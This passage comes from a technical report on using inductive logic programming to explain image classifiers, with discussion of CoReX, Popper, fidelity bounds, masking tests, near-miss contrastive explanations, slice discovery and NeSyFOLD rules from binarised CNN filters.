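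### Aleph and Popper

The rules also depend on the learner. Finzel and colleagues repeated the experiments with Popper, an ILP system that Andrew Cropper and Rolf Morel introduced in 2021. Aleph builds its rules around one positive example at a time. Popper tests complete sets of rules and uses each failure to narrow the search, in a loop of three steps:

1. **Generate.** Popper proposes a set of rules that breaks none of the constraints collected so far, and tries small sets before larger ones.
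2. **Test.** It checks which positive and negative examples the rules cover.
3. **Constrain.** If the rules fail, Popper works out which other sets must fail for the same reason, and excludes them.

The towers and houses from the first part of this report show how the third step lets Popper rule out many candidates without testing them. Suppose Popper tests the rule that every building with a brick wall is a tower. This rule misses t2, which has plaster walls. Adding conditions could only make the rule cover fewer buildings, so Popper excludes all stricter versions. The rule also wrongly covers h1, which has brick walls. Removing conditions or adding a second rule could not fix that error, so Popper excludes those options too. Because Popper considers whole sets of rules, it can also learn recursive definitions, which Aleph struggles to learn.

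For CoReX, Finzel and colleagues guided Popper's search in two ways. In one setting, a rule had to establish that the concepts were present before it could relate them. In the other, it had to start with a relation and fill in the concepts afterwards. Each run lasted at most 30 minutes. The table gives the number of filters in the rules, with fidelity in brackets:

| Images and target class | Aleph | Popper, concepts first | Popper, relations first |
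|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso, training | 44 (0.986) | 3 (0.875) | 193 (0.866) |
| Picasso, test | 31 (0.998) | 9 (0.890) | 296 (0.846) |
| Adience, training, women | 10 (1.000) | 2 (0.998) | 286 (0.998) |
| Adience, training, men | 9 (1.000) | 2 (1.000) | 390 (1.000) |
| Teapots | 10 (0.997) | 3 (1.000) | 370 (1.000) |
| Vases | 13 (0.997) | 3 (0.997) | 414 (0.885) |
| PathMNIST, training | 6 (1.000) | 3 (1.000) | 176 (1.000) |

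Aleph did better on the Picasso faces, where a few filters were not enough and Popper's longer lists did not help. On most other tasks, Popper needed only two or three filters to match the network about as well as Aleph did, as long as it started with the concepts. Rules this short are far easier to name and read. Starting with relations produced rules with hundreds of filters, too many for anyone to understand as an explanation.

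For the photographs of men in the Adience training set, three sets of rules, using 2, 9 and 390 filters, agreed with the network on all 400 pictures. They therefore have the same fidelity, though they cannot all describe equally well how the network decides. It also seems unlikely that two of VGG16's 512 filters determine the classification alone, especially since switching off the nine filters in Aleph's rules, along with eight unused ones, lowered F1 only from 0.9913 to 0.9896.

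## Whether the rule describes the classifier

Fidelity is the main evidence that a learned rule explains a network. But very different rules can have the same fidelity, as the three sets of rules for photographs of men showed. Part of the problem is that high fidelity is almost automatic when the classifier is accurate.

### Why an accurate classifier and a true rule agree

Suppose a classifier with two classes errs on a share a of the images, and a rule errs on a share b. Where both are right, they agree. Every disagreement therefore falls on an image where at least one of them is wrong, which gives

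disagreement ≤ a + b

and a fidelity of at least 1 − a − b. The exact disagreement is a + b − 2c, where c is the share of images on which both err, because two wrong answers also match when there are only two classes. If the classifier is right on 99% of the images and the rule on 98%, they must agree on at least 97%. The derivation makes no assumption about how the classifier reaches its answers.

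On the Picasso faces, all three networks were right on more than 99% of the 1,998 test pictures, so each made at most 19 mistakes. Someone who had never run the networks could write down the definition of a normal face, with the eyes at the top, the nose in the middle and the mouth at the bottom. This definition makes no mistakes when applied to the true positions of the features, so b is zero and its fidelity to each network is at least 99.05%. The lowest fidelity that Rabold and colleagues reported for their learned rules was also 99.05%.

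The CoReX results on the same kind of faces fit this pattern. In the sample of 500 training pictures, VGG16 wrongly accepted seven mixed-up faces and made no other mistakes. The rules disagreed with VGG16 on seven pictures. If these were the same seven, the rules labelled every picture correctly but reproduced none of the network's mistakes.

Rabold also considers it a strength of the rules that they reproduce the known structure of a normal face. But a rule learner that receives almost perfect labels should recover that structure whatever the network relied on. VGG16 passes positions on to its final layers, and the faces are frontal portraits, so the network could have detected a nose near the centre of the picture and a mouth lower down without comparing their positions. Or it could have responded to small patches that show a mouth just above a chin. In either case, "The nose is above the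 mouth" would be true of the accepted faces. Moving all the features slightly down the face without changing their arrangement would help to separate these possibilities, because a network that relied only on the arrangement should give the same output.

### Rules that repeat the network's mistakes

A less accurate classifier provides a harder test. On the 400 Adience test photographs, the network made 57 mistakes: it labelled 36 men as women and missed 21 of the women. A rule that always gave the true label would therefore have disagreed with the network 57 times, for a fidelity of 85.75%. CoReX's rules for women disagreed with it only once, so they must have repeated at least 56 of its mistakes.

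The bound cannot explain this result. The rules captured something about the network's answers that the true labels don't contain. They used only ten filters, and a single rule covered 169 of the 215 photographs, so they weren't just a list of exceptions.

One reason for caution is that Aleph had apparently learned the rules from the same 400 test photographs used to evaluate them. Aleph had also learned rules from 400 training photographs. Finzel and colleagues could have run a real test by applying those rules to the test photographs, since the filter numbers refer to the same detectors in both samples.

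The published lists give some idea of how well the rules might have carried over. These are the three rules for women that covered the most photographs in each sample:

| Training photographs | Test photographs |
|---|---|
| 259 above 439 | 259 above 496 |
| 132 above 496 | 157 left of 259 |
| 157 above 496 | 157 above 439 |

Filters 157, 259, 439 and 496 appear in both columns, but no pair appears twice in the same relation. The filters seem to have mattered more than how Aleph paired them. For men, the leading rule was the same in both samples (259 above 417), so some rules may well carry over.

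The other reason for caution is that CoReX's facts already depend partly on the network's score. When the network mistakes a man for a woman, his photograph may acquire the same positive signs as photographs of women, and a rule about those signs will cover him too. This may explain some of the 56 repeated mistakes. To find out how many, one could learn the rules again from facts that don't depend on the score, such as where each filter responds most strongly.

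### What masking leaves untested

Comparing answers leaves the network alone. Stronger tests change something and observe whether the answer changes. Here is how three kinds of test would deal with the rule that a teapot has its spout to the right of its handle:

| Test | What the researcher changes | Networks that the test may fail to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of outputs | nothing | any two that give the same answers on the sample |
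| Masking a concept | sets the spout filter to zero | one that needs a spout anywhere, and one that needs it right of the handle |
| Rearranging the image | moves the spout to the other side | one that relies on the arrangement, and one that fails on strange pictures |

CoReX's experiment belongs in the second row. Switching off the spout filter removes the spout and all its relations to anything else. If the answer then changes, the network needed the spout, but the spout's position may not have mattered. Testing the relation would require leaving both filters on and moving the region where one of them responds. This move cannot change the score of the ResNet50 network that classified tissue, because its final layer receives no information about position.

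Even as a test of concepts, the experiment lacks a control. The network failed on the Picasso test pictures when Finzel and colleagues switched off the 31 filters in the rules, in addition to 162 unused ones. They did not try switching off 31 of the other 319 filters in the facts, which had passed the relevance threshold but appeared in no rule. A network that has already lost 162 filters may fail when it loses any 31 relevant ones. A fair control would be to switch off many random sets of 31 from the 319, matched for relevance, and compare the damage.

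Finzel and colleagues argue that when the filters in the rules were removed, the remaining relevant filters could not fully compensate. That seems right for the Picasso faces, though it could be equally true if other sets of filters were removed. Elsewhere the remaining filters did compensate. For example, removing ten of the rules' filters from the teapot network did not lower its F1.

F1 can also miss changes in the network's answers. It compares them with the true labels, so a corrected mistake can offset a new one. On the Adience test photographs, switching off five supposedly irrelevant filters raised F1 slightly, from 0.8702 to 0.8708. Counting the changed answers and measuring how much the network's scores moved would have given more information about the filters.

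Rearranging the image comes closest to testing a relation. LIME-Aleph did this by swapping coloured squares, but the method fails when the parts have different outlines. The Picasso faces would have suited this kind of test, since the researchers already had a program that could paste features anywhere. VGG16's rule would accept a face with one eye in its normal place and the other on the chin, and existing methods can test whether VGG16 would too. If the network rejected most faces of this kind, the rule would describe it incorrectly despite a fidelity of 99.60%.

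### Do image classifiers use arrangement at all?

A relational rule can only describe a network that responds to how parts are arranged, and for a long time there were reasons to doubt that image classifiers do. BagNet, a 2019 network, adds up evidence from small patches regardless of their position, yet it recognises many ordinary photographs. Researchers have also cut photographs into squares and shuffled the squares. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) found that most networks still classified these pictures well, though the task ranged from almost trivial for some networks to very hard for others, including the VGG family.

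This mildly supports the rules about VGG16, because a network that ignored arrangement would still classify most shuffled pictures correctly. But shuffling also cuts parts in half and creates edges that no real object has, and either could cause errors in a network that only detects parts.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test in which both arrangements show a recognizable object. An image generator paints 16 square patches that form, say, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. Since the patches are identical, a classifier has to use their arrangement to get both pictures right. Its score is the share of pairs in which it names both objects correctly. With nine categories, guessing succeeds in about 1% of pairs (1/9 × 1/9).

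The 86 models they tested ranged from almost no sensitivity to arrangement up to nearly human performance. Two transformers of the same size make the contrast clear. (A transformer is a type of network that splits an image into patches and lets each patch draw on information from all the others.)

| Model | Correct on ImageNet | Both pictures of a pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, trained on labelled photographs | 76.35% | 23.61% |
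| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on images with text | 74.96% | 77.78% |

The models have almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but one is far better at using arrangement. Transformers trained on images with text or on images without labels scored highest. The CNNs in the Bamberg experiments belong to neither group. Training methods that make a network prefer shape to texture barely raised the score.

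Doshi and colleagues also looked for the mechanism in DINOv2, a transformer that scored 61.11%, by restricting one layer at a time so that each patch could draw only on its immediate surroundings. The score collapsed when they restricted the middle layers this way, but changed little when they blocked the nearby patches and left the distant ones. BagNet, which has no access to distant patches, scored close to chance, so the seams between patches don't reveal the answer. However, the generated paintings look different from photographs, and a low score may partly reflect a model's difficulty with the style.

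*Semantic Apertures* (Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou, 2026) presents a more recent benchmark that separates the arrangement of a shape from what fills it. Each test picture looks like a fogged mirror with a shape wiped into it. The shape comes from a photograph of one object, such as a guitar, and an unrelated scene shows through it. ResNet-50 recognised 91.0% of the original photographs, 32.2% of the shapes in black on grey, and 1.6% of the mirror pictures. The best of the eight models, SigLIP2, recognised 23.1% of the mirror pictures. Most of the drop between the plain shapes and the mirror pictures came when the fog was added, before any competing scene appeared, so low contrast may explain much of it.

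Even so, arrangement had an effect. Vadaei and colleagues compared each correct shape with scrambled versions that covered exactly the same area, and the correct shape produced more evidence for the right category. The scrambled versions also differed in other geometric properties, so arrangement may not explain the whole difference. Still, the comparison shows why answers alone are a poor guide, since a classifier's score can respond to arrangement even when its answer stays wrong. Fidelity would miss such an effect because it counts only answers.

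Finding out whether a network uses arrangement therefore requires testing that network. The rules can't show this, because Aleph may use any relation that separates the examples, even one the network ignores.

### Errors in the facts

CoReX also depends on the heatmaps that supply its facts. Rabold calls attribution methods "a reliable and well-studied way" of examining what matters to a model. Researchers can measure this reliability in several ways. They can hide the regions with the highest relevance and check that the score falls faster than when they hide random regions. They can shift the image by a few pixels and check that the heatmap moves with it. They can also replace the network's learned weights with random numbers, which should change the heatmap because no learned behaviour remains to explain.

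Masking filters is a version of the first check. Relevance did not do well on the tissue slides, where the discarded filters together mattered more than the filters in the rules. Finzel and colleagues did not report how the heatmaps behaved on shifted images or with random weights.

Small errors in position matter because CoReX turns positions into yes-or-no facts. Its `above_of` relation compares the centres of two regions, with no margin. In the earlier teapot example, the spout was five pixels higher than the handle. If noise in the heatmap lowered the centre of the spout by six pixels, "the spout is above the handle" would become "the spout is below the handle", and Aleph would treat the new fact as equally certain. A user could estimate how often this happens by computing the facts for several slightly shifted copies of each image and counting how many relations change.

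The 2020 method was less prone to such errors because the eyes, nose and mouth are far apart. In CoReX, two filters may respond to neighbouring or overlapping regions.

### Erasing concepts to find what a decision needs

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that tests explanations on the network itself instead of fitting them to its answers. The method looks for two kinds of concept sets. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that is enough to keep the network's answer, whatever happens to the other concepts. A contrastive explanation is a set whose removal changes the answer. Both kinds of set are minimal, meaning that they contain no superfluous concepts.

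Suppose a photograph contains a harbour, water and a hull, and the network outputs "ship" if it detects the harbour, or if it detects both the water and the hull. The two abductive explanations are {harbour} and {water, hull}. Changing the output requires removing at least one concept from each, so the contrastive explanations are {harbour, water} and {harbour, hull}. Each contrastive set shares a concept with each abductive set, because any abductive set left intact would keep the output the same. One of the three search algorithms uses this connection to find both kinds of explanation together.

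The method splits the network into a first part, which turns the image into a vector z, and a final part, which turns z into an answer. Erasing a concept means changing z. If c is the concept's vector, scaled to length 1, the simplest way is

r = z − (c · z) c

For z = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), the result is r = (0, 4), which contains nothing in the direction of c. Concept vectors often overlap, so erasing "harbour" this way could also weaken "water". Canizales and colleagues therefore propose a version that sets the erased concepts' scores to zero and leaves the other scores unchanged. They compare it with two existing erasure methods.

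The concept vectors come from CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same space. A few captions about harbours are enough to produce a vector for "harbour", so no one has to label examples of each concept. A learned linear map translates between CLIP's space and the network's.

Checking a set by brute force is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 300 concepts allows 2³⁰⁰ choices of what to erase. Canizales and colleagues assume that if the network gives its original answer with some concepts erased, it still gives that answer when any of them is restored. They can then check an abductive explanation with one run, by erasing every concept outside the set and seeing whether the answer stays the same.

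The assumption holds only in part. The researchers took sets that had passed this check, restored up to ten random concepts one after another, and tested the answer at each step. The answer stayed the same in 52.5% to 99.1% of cases, depending on the network and the type of decision, so "enough to keep the answer" is closer to "usually enough". Canizales and colleagues prove that the contrastive explanations don't depend on the assumption. These explanations are the smallest sets of concepts whose erasure changes the answer, so checking sets directly for that change finds them all.

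The experiments used CLIP itself, ResNet18 and VGG19 on photographs of animals and objects and on satellite images. For cars that ResNet18 classified correctly, one search found an average of 548 abductive explanations per image, but ten or fewer explanations were enough to cover every image in most of the groups studied. Some explanations were sensible, such as {forest} for deer, but others were odd, such as the combination of boat, sausage, wreck and sea for ships. The network may have responded to something that looks like a sausage, or the vector for "sausage" may have captured something else. Similarly, Canizales and colleagues think the linear maps may be the cause of VGG19's many implausible explanations.

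This method counts a set as an explanation only if no smaller part of it would suffice. CoReX's masking lacks this safeguard. It switches off all the filters in its rules together, and some of them may contribute nothing.

It doesn't include relations. An explanation is a list of concepts, and erasing "window" from the vector removes windows in every position. The tower and the house, which have three windows each, could therefore both have {window} as their explanation. The heatmap failed on the same pair. A test for relational rules would need an operation that changes a concept's position without removing the concept.

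### The case for an imperfect rule

Supporters of rule-based surrogates don't claim that the rules are complete. Rabold describes a trade-off in which a readable explanation has to simplify the network's behaviour, and any simplification loses something. On this view, a rule is useful if it helps an expert find a mistake by the classifier that nobody would otherwise have noticed.

Finzel and colleagues found that one of the Adience test photographs the network had labelled as a woman matched none of the rules and actually showed a man. They conclude that images outside the rules can point to abnormal behaviour. But looking for such images would miss many mistakes, because rules that closely imitate a network will cover most of its mistakes too. Of the 36 men the network mislabelled as women, the rules covered 35, just as they covered the women.

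The contents of the rules may be more useful than their exceptions. For example, the rule about a smiling mouth suggested that the network might associate smiling with women. A user can check this without trusting the rule. If the network does make this association, smiling men should be more common among the 36 mislabelled men than among the men it classified correctly, and unsmiling women should be more common among the 21 women it missed. Sorting the 400 photographs by expression would take an afternoon, and would be worth doing even if Aleph had found the pattern by accident.

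This argument works best when a rule contains something suspicious. A sensible rule gives the user no reason to look further, even when they should. VGG16's rule for the Picasso faces includes a nose above a mouth, and it would look just as reassuring if the network had used only the nose's distance from the edge of the picture.

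## Using rules to contrast classes and correct errors

When a classifier labels a teapot as a vase, a user who asks why usually wants to know why it chose "vase" and not "teapot". A contrastive explanation answers that question, so it can leave out the features that teapots and vases share. Learned rules suit this purpose because they list the conditions for belonging to a class, and a program can check which condition an image fails.

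### Finding the condition that fails

CoReX includes a Prolog program for this task. Finzel and colleagues match the facts about a misclassified image against a rule for its correct class, such as the rule that covers the most images. The program then describes the missing concepts or relations in words. For example, the only condition in the earlier teapot rule is `right_of(A, pos(A,spout), pos(A,handle))`.

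Suppose the network labels teapot t9 as a vase, and the facts about t9 are:

```
pos(t9,spout).   pos(t9,handle).
left_of(t9, pos(t9,spout), pos(t9,handle)).
```

The program finds no fact that places the spout to the right of the handle, so it can report that t9 does not count as a teapot because its spout is not to the right of its handle.

Another teapot, t10, might fail the same condition because its facts don't mention a spout. In a third teapot, the spout might have negative relevance, so the facts contain `neg` where the rule requires `pos`. The same condition fails in all three cases, so a helpful message has to specify which part is missing.

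One failed condition only partly explains why an image falls outside a class, because most classes have several rules and the image must fail all of them.

The failed condition explains why the rules reject an image, which matters only if the network rejects it too. The facts for the teapot in front of the tree did not include its spout. The program's explanation would therefore be that the object is not a teapot because it has no spout, although the network had classified it as a teapot.

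### Near misses

For an image that does belong to the class, the contrast has to come from a second example. The computer scientist Patrick Winston proposed a way to choose one in his 1970 doctoral thesis, which used arches made of toy blocks. An arch has two pillars with a gap between them and a roof on top. A tower of blocks differs from an arch in so many ways that comparing the two reveals little. Two touching pillars with a roof are a "near miss" because they lack only the gap, so comparing them with an arch shows that the gap matters.

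Winston used near misses to teach a program. Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2021), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming Based on a Near Miss*, reversed the direction and used them to explain a learned rule to people. Their algorithm, GenME, works as follows:

1. Match the rule to the example being explained, which gives each variable a value.
2. Replace a condition with its opposite. The user lists the permitted swaps, such as `female` for `male`.
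3. Search the known non-members for examples that satisfy the changed rule.
4. Rank them by degree, the number of variables whose values have changed.

The researchers demonstrated this on a family of ten people, with the rule

```
grandfather(A,B) :- male(A), parent(A,C), parent(C,B).
```

Ian is Kate's grandfather because he is male and the parent of Tom, who is Kate's parent. Ten people form 100 ordered pairs (counting each person paired with themselves), and four of these are a grandfather and grandchild. GenME searched the other 96 and found eight near misses. The family tree shows which ones they must be:

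| Change to the rule | A and B | C | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| `male` becomes `female` | Jodie, Kate | Tom | 1 |
| | Jodie, Mat | Tom | 2 |
| | Lynn, Kate | Charlie | 2 |
| | Lynn, Mat | Charlie | 3 |
| both `parent` conditions become `child` | Mat, Ian | Tom | 2 |
| | Mat, Jodie | Tom | 2 |
| | Mat, Alan | Charlie | 3 |
| | Mat, Lynn | Charlie | 3 |

The closest to Ian is Jodie, Kate's grandmother, who differs from him only in being female. Mat, Ian's grandson, shows that the direction of the parent relation matters. The user had specified that the two `parent` conditions must change together. If only the second had changed, the rule would have described a man who has a child with B, such as Ian with Jodie, which has little to do with being a grandfather.

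Sometimes the changed rule fits most non-members. In a test on computer files that could be deleted, Rabold and colleagues swapped "older" for "newer", and 68 of the 80 non-members counted as near misses. Only one had degree 1, so narrowing them down depended mostly on the ranking.

The ranking is harder to apply to images, because the degree depends on how the facts name the parts. In the arch experiment, the same block names appeared in several structures. The arch and its nearest miss both consisted of blocks a1, b and c, so only the name of the structure changed and the degree was 1. In the Picasso method of 2020, every image has its own parts, so moving to another image changes all the variables. In CoReX's teapot rule, the only variable is the image, so every miss would have degree 1 under the rule as written. In both cases, the user could not tell from the degree which vase is most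 like the teapot.

Neither the family example nor the arch example involved a neural network. When a rule imitates a network, a near miss shows where the rule's boundary lies, but the network's boundary may be different. A user could check this by running the network on the near miss.

*Explaining with Attribute-Based and Relational Near Misses* (Finzel, Kuhn and colleagues, 2024) applies near misses to the medical problem of distinguishing facial expressions of pain from those of disgust. It contrasts an expression with a similar one from the other class. An attribute-based near miss differs in which features are present, such as a wrinkled nose, while a relational near miss can have the same features but differ in how they relate to each other.

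### Contrasting an image with its closest neighbour

A later study from Bamberg, *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025), selected the second example by similarity and used no rules. It used a VGG16 network retrained on 622 teapots and 636 vases. For a given teapot, the program finds the correctly classified vase with the most similar activations. Concept relevance propagation then scores the filters for both images, and the program removes the concepts the images share. The resulting explanation is that the network classified the image as "teapot" instead of "vase" because the image contains certain concepts and lacks others.

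The researchers wanted to know whether the most relevant concepts give the shortest explanations. They ranked the concepts of each image by relevance and divided them into four ranges, each holding a quarter of the total relevance. The median length of an explanation rose from range to range:

| Range | Median number of concepts |
|---|---|
| Very strong | 17 |
| Strong | 40 |
| Low | 78 |
| Very low | 100 |

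The study treats this increase as evidence that highly relevant concepts distinguish the classes more efficiently, but the way the ranges are defined would produce much of it anyway. Suppose an image has one concept with a relevance of 10, two with 5, two with 3, two with 2, and ten with 1. The total is 40, so each range holds 10, and the four ranges contain one, two, four and ten concepts. It takes more weak concepts to make up a quarter of the total, and longer lists can contain more differences. Even the shortest explanations have a median of 17 concepts, which is a lot to read.

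To test robustness, the researchers altered the images and checked whether the explanations stayed the same length. Turning an image upside down significantly changed the length only in the "very low" range, while turning it 10 degrees did so in every other range. Random noise changed the length in all four ranges, but the researchers describe the explanations of noisy images as shorter in one place and longer in another. The signs of the test statistics for noise fit "longer", if they follow the same convention as those for rotation.

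An explanation can change while its length stays the same, since 17 other concepts could replace the original 17. The study did not track which concepts changed. It also compared only sets of concepts, so an upside-down teapot could keep the same explanation even though its spout had moved to the other side of the handle.

### Sorting images by the rules that cover them

Contrasts deal with one image at a time. To find patterns across many images, Finzel and colleagues grouped them by the exact combination of CoReX rules that covered each one. For example, an image covered by rules 1 and 3 belongs to a different group from one covered by rule 1 alone. Large groups show what is typical of a class, while small groups and images that no rule covers may deserve a closer look.

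This works best when a few rules cover most of a class, as they did for the photographs of women. With the Picasso faces, 117 test pictures each matched a combination of rules that no other picture shared, so there was little to group.

The images that no learned rule covered included the teapot in front of the tree and the man whom the network had labelled as a woman. The network was right about the teapot and wrong about the man, so an uncovered image is worth checking but not necessarily misclassified. The lack of a match shows only that the facts describing the man's image fit none of the learned rules. Finzel and colleagues go further and infer that the network used none of its most relevant concepts to classify him.

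A different problem appeared in a small group of photographs labelled as women. The rule covering them included a concept that turned out to be an artefact at the border of the image. Such an artefact has nothing to do with a person's sex, so a user would want the classifier to ignore it.

### Changing the rules or changing the network

CoReX lets the user exclude an unwanted concept in two ways. The user can give Aleph a constraint that forbids rules mentioning the concept or a particular relation, or mask (switch off) the corresponding filter in the network.

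Finzel and colleagues tried a constraint that excluded the border artefact from the rules. The new rules Aleph learned covered all the previous examples except one outlier, a photograph with the artefact. The researchers considered this desirable because the rules used other concepts that worked equally well for the remaining photographs.

But the network had not changed. It still labelled the outlier as a woman, and if it had relied on the border before, it still did. The new rules looked more sensible but matched the network's predictions slightly less well. A user who saw only these rules would have missed the one clue that something was wrong. A constraint can show whether the rules work without a concept, but it can also hide a fault that the explanation was supposed to reveal.

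Only masking can correct the classifier, and the correction applies to every image. This is an advantage if the filter responds only to border artefacts. But some filters, such as the one for watermarks and whiskers, are used for several classes, and masking one would affect all those classes. Finzel and colleagues therefore suggest trying a constraint first when the problem is a single outlier or misclassified image.

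Their own masking experiments tested only whether the network needed the filters, not whether masking them corrects its mistakes. Testing for correction would mean masking a filter that a user had identified as harmful, then counting how many mistakes disappeared and how many new ones appeared.

### Rules for the images a classifier gets wrong

Rules can also guide a correction through new training data. Collevati, Eiter and Higuera, in *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, changed what the positive examples stand for. The images that a model gets wrong become the positive examples, and those it gets right become the negative ones. The learned rules then describe what the difficult images have in common:

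```
hard(A) :- contains(A,B), utility_bike(B), north(B).
```

The researchers call a group of images with shared attributes a slice, and they aim to find slices on which the model performs badly. For example, an image is hard for the model if it contains a utility bike facing north.

They tested the method on failures they had created on purpose. The first data set, Super-CLEVR, consists of computer-generated scenes with several vehicles, which a model called YOLOv5 had to locate and classify. In a training set of 10,000 images, five types of vehicle each made up only 0.05% of all vehicles. Rarity alone did not cause errors, since the model found all of the rare vehicles when it only had to separate air vehicles from land vehicles. It failed when similar vehicles belonged to different classes, such as utility bikes ("urban bicycle") and mountain bikes ("sports bicycle").

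Three ILP systems, including Popper, then learned rules under various settings. Collevati and colleagues pooled the rules for each weak class and kept a description if at least a third of them agreed on it. They generated 500 new images for each rare type, in line with these descriptions, and trained the model further. One class was still below their target of 95%, so they repeated the process with 500 more utility bikes facing north. The table shows the share of vehicles in each class that the model classified correctly:

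| Class | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban bicycle | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| Sports motorcycle | 86% | 96% | 96% |
| Specialised bus | 91% | 96% | 97% |
| Off-road car | 92% | 98% | 97% |

The second data set used ImageNet photographs of eleven types of vehicle, grouped into five classes. Four types were rare: tandem bicycles, for example, had only 27 images, compared with 500 for each common type. The rules identified all four rare types, while Popper alone found just one. After the researchers added 1,866 photographs of these types and retrained the model, its accuracy rose from 80.32% to 90.55%. Accuracy on vans fell from 88.00% to 85.75%, probably because the model now recognised similar vehicles more readily.

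The improvement is large, but it is unclear how much of it came from using the rules. The new photographs enlarged the training set by about half, and the researchers compared the retrained model with the original, not with a model trained on the same number of extra photographs chosen at random. They also knew which types of vehicle were rare, and counting the errors for each type would probably have led them to the tandem bicycles without the rules.

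The utility bikes are a better example of what rules can add. The researchers had made these bikes rare without regard to direction, but the rules showed that the model had particular trouble with those facing north or south. A count by vehicle type would not have shown this.

The method takes its facts from descriptions of the images, whereas CoReX takes them from the network. The image generator supplied the descriptions for Super-CLEVR, and for ImageNet the language model GPT-4.1 wrote them and people corrected them. The rules can therefore name any attribute in the descriptions, whether or not the network detects it. They show when the network fails, but the cause may be something the descriptions leave out. So far the rules cover only the attributes of single objects, so they could not express that the network fails when a bicycle stands next to a car.

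## Rules from filters, transformers and vision-language models (2020–2026)

CoReX takes its facts from heatmaps inside the network, and Collevati and colleagues took theirs from written descriptions of the images. Other researchers have tried filters that are either on or off, collections of common-sense knowledge, and large language models. Some of these methods explain an existing classifier, while others build a new one that is easier to read. Most of them leave out relations between parts, which were the main reason for using logic rules.

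### Filters as true-or-false facts

In 2020, Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi presented ERIC (Extracting Relations Inferred from Convolutions), which uses the simplest kind of fact about an image, whether a certain filter responded to it. ERIC turns each filter in the last convolutional layer into a true-or-false statement, then learns rules with an algorithm similar to a decision tree. The relations in its name are logical ones between filters, such as one being on while another is off, and do not describe where anything is in the picture.

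Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, use the same kind of facts with a different rule learner:

1. Train a CNN and run all the training images through it.
2. Reduce each filter's activation map to one number, its norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared values.
3. Give each filter a threshold, θ = 0.6 · mean + 0.7 · standard deviation, computed from its norms across the training images.
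4. Fill in a table with a row for each image and a column for each filter, writing 1 if the norm exceeds the threshold and 0 if not.
5. Learn rules from the table with a program called FOLD-SE-M.

If a filter's norms have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, its threshold is 2.4 + 1.4 = 3.8. An image with a norm of 3.9 counts as activating the filter, although its response is slightly below average. Both this image and one with a norm of 12 get a 1 in the table.

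FOLD-SE-M learns rules with exceptions, in the style of "birds fly unless they are penguins". It first looks for conditions that cover many positive examples, and it tolerates some negative ones. It then swaps the positive and negative examples and runs again, to find out what the wrongly covered images have in common. A rule for bathrooms might read:

```
target(X,bathroom) :- bathtub(X), not bed(X), not ab1(X).
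```

Here `ab1` stands for "abnormal", and another rule defines it. The program tries the rules in order, starting at the top.

The rules replace every layer after the last convolutional one. They can serve as a surrogate for the full network, if their answers are compared with its answers, or as part of a new classifier that makes its own decisions. In the new classifier, the rules that fired determine the answer from the filters' outputs, but people still have to interpret what each filter detects.

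Padalkar and colleagues tested the method with VGG16 on photographs of rooms and on German traffic signs. Each cell below gives fidelity, accuracy and the total number of conditions in the rules:

| Task | Accuracy of the CNN | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD after sparse training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 0.97 | 0.89 / 0.89 / 52 | 0.93 / 0.92 / 28 | 0.93 / 0.92 / 12 |
| 3 kinds of room | 0.94 | 0.82 / 0.81 / 118 | 0.85 / 0.84 / 49 | 0.87 / 0.86 / 16 |
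| 5 kinds of room | 0.85 | 0.65 / 0.63 / 171 | 0.67 / 0.64 / 131 | 0.70 / 0.67 / 30 |
| 10 kinds of room | 0.70 | 0.39 / 0.36 / 208 | 0.46 / 0.42 / 131 | 0.49 / 0.44 / 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 0.98 | 0.73 / 0.73 / 626 | 0.75 / 0.75 / 418 | 0.85 / 0.85 / 99 |

NeSyFOLD's published average fidelity is 0.78 and ERIC's is 0.70, but NeSyFOLD's average includes two tasks with outdoor scenes for which ERIC's fidelity is unknown. On the five tasks in the table, NeSyFOLD averages 0.73 and ERIC averages 0.70. NeSyFOLD has a clearer advantage in size, because it needs fewer conditions than ERIC on every task.

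Sparse training shortens the rules much further by continuing to train the CNN with an extra penalty, so that only a few filters respond strongly to each class. This is sensible when building a classifier that should be readable, but it doesn't help explain a network already in use, because the short rules describe the retrained network.

With ten kinds of room, the rules explain the network poorly, disagreeing with it on more than half of the images. Replacing the network with the rules also lowers accuracy from 0.70 to 0.42. Padalkar and colleagues attribute this to the conversion to ones and zeros, which loses more information as the number of classes grows. The traffic sign results fit this explanation. The CNN is right 98% of the time, so its filters carry enough information to tell the signs apart, but much of that information is lost when each filter is reduced to two states.

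### Names for the filters

The rules first identify filters by number, as in CoReX. NeSyFOLD can automatically replace the numbers with words using ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have labelled the object each pixel belongs to. The program takes the ten images that activate a filter most strongly, enlarges the filter's activation map for each image to the image's size and uses it as a mask. It then calculates how much of the unmasked area each kind of object fills. If cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, and the user allows a margin of 0.1 below the top score, the filter's name becomes "cabinets1 door1".

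This is the only step where the method uses something like a heatmap. The mask shows where a filter responds, but not how much the response contributed to the decision. The score also measures area, so it probably favours large objects. A filter that responds to taps could be named "wall" if the enlarged map spills onto the tiles.

To check the names, the researchers looked at test images through the masks and counted a name as correct if at least one of its objects was visible. A wider margin gave better results, but it also produced longer names, which have more chances to be right. Sparse training improved the results overall while keeping the names shorter, which is better evidence that the filters had become more specific.

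### A sparse layer for transformers

A vision transformer has no convolutional filters that could play this role, and its individual neurons are hard to name. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe the underlying problem, superposition, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*. A network often has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so it spreads each feature over many neurons, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A common remedy is a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that converts the activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

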